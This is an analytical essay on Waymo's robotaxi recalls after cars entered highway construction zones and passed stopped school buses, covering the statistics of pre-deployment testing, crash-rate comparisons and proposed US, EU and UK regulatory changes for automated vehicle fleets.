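TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that a service that could not reliably detect cones and closure signs was not ready for highways. The entry test does seem to have been too weak here, because anyone listing freeway hazards would include closed lanes. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, makes the opposite case, using the example of police traffic breaks, in which patrol cars weave across all lanes to slow everyone down. Hogan expects makers to solve countless such situations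 only as their cars meet them. That is true of situations nobody has thought of, but Californian police use traffic breaks routinely, so a tester could have staged one.

Use on the road also showed that the June repair was inadequate. There were 13 recorded entries before it and 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate fell. The filing describes the software changes but gives no results from testing them.

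A modest test might have caught this. A tester needs 299 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of encounters end in a closed lane. At ten minutes each, that is about 50 hours on a closed track, or ten hours with five cars. The layouts would have to vary, because 299 passes through one arrangement of cones mostly test that arrangement. Waymo may have run such tests without publishing them, and staged closures may lack whatever caused the failures on real roads.

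A similar thing may have happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's software update had failed, since most of the violations happened after the company said the update was installed.

Monitoring after deployment worked better in another case. A Waymo car followed an officer's hand signals at a junction, lost sight of the officer and had a collision. The company had updated its cars by 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. If every change had required a new certificate, the whole fleet might have kept the fault for months.

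The utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion through a separate process in August, two months after the first closed-lane recall. Its staff could consider only the passenger safety plan. San Diego's transit agency had warned that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout, but staff ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. This division of responsibility may make legal sense, but it meant that evidence from the road had no effect on this approval.

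### What it cost to learn on the road

Nobody was hurt in the 24 recorded events, but even 24 independent events without an injury would be compatible with an injury rate of up to 12% per event. These events were not independent, because seven cars entered construction lanes in the same area on the same day, so the evidence is even weaker. Road workers also bore some of the risk without having agreed to it.

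Waymo also went without freeway service for about five weeks in May and June, and has been without it again since November, with no return date. According to the June filing, the company's own committees imposed the spring restrictions and decided on the recall. In California, the DMV will now decide when the cars return, and it wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Repeated evaluation has therefore led back to an entry test, which a regulator will judge.

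These failures are compatible with Waymo's excellent crash record. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. But it said in its January letter that the comparison covers surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways.

Even an overall crash rate that included freeways could hide a problem on them. Suppose a fleet drives 95 million miles on streets with 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, and 5 million on freeways with 0.21, which is no better than human drivers. The fleet would have about two serious crashes in 100 million miles, still 90% below the human rate. A regulator therefore needs separate figures for each kind of road, and should count closed-lane entries as well as crashes. Restricting the cars to city streets while Waymo works on the problem keeps most of the benefit, and seems better than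 ignoring the entries or stopping the whole service.

### Recovery plans for a whole fleet

The UN rules are already under revision. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the European Commission proposed on 2 October 2026 to add an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan were failures of this kind. A useful plan would state how many cars can stop at once before the company suspends its service, and how quickly the company can clear the roads.

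The Commission also wants to link findings on the road explicitly to corrective action and review of the approval. Under such a rule, the six entries in Phoenix might have led an outside authority to examine Waymo's freeway permission before the seven entries in the Bay Area. That depends on which events a company must report. The UK has pointed out that the current definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, and the Commission proposes objective, measurable criteria.

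Another of the Commission's papers suggests tracking warning signs of crashes. In records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. That measure would probably have missed Waymo's problem, because a car alone in a closed lane has plenty of space ahead. Regulators would also need indicators for violations that don't bring a car close to anything.

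The UK has suggested considering requirements for how a car should behave when the remote help it expects doesn't arrive, which was the problem in San Francisco. It also notes that the rules don't cover switching a system back on after a fault has cleared. These are proposals for a second phase of work, planned for 2026 to 2028. In the US, NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving and lists work zones as a possible chapter. The guidance will be voluntary, and the comment period runs until at least 31 July 2027.
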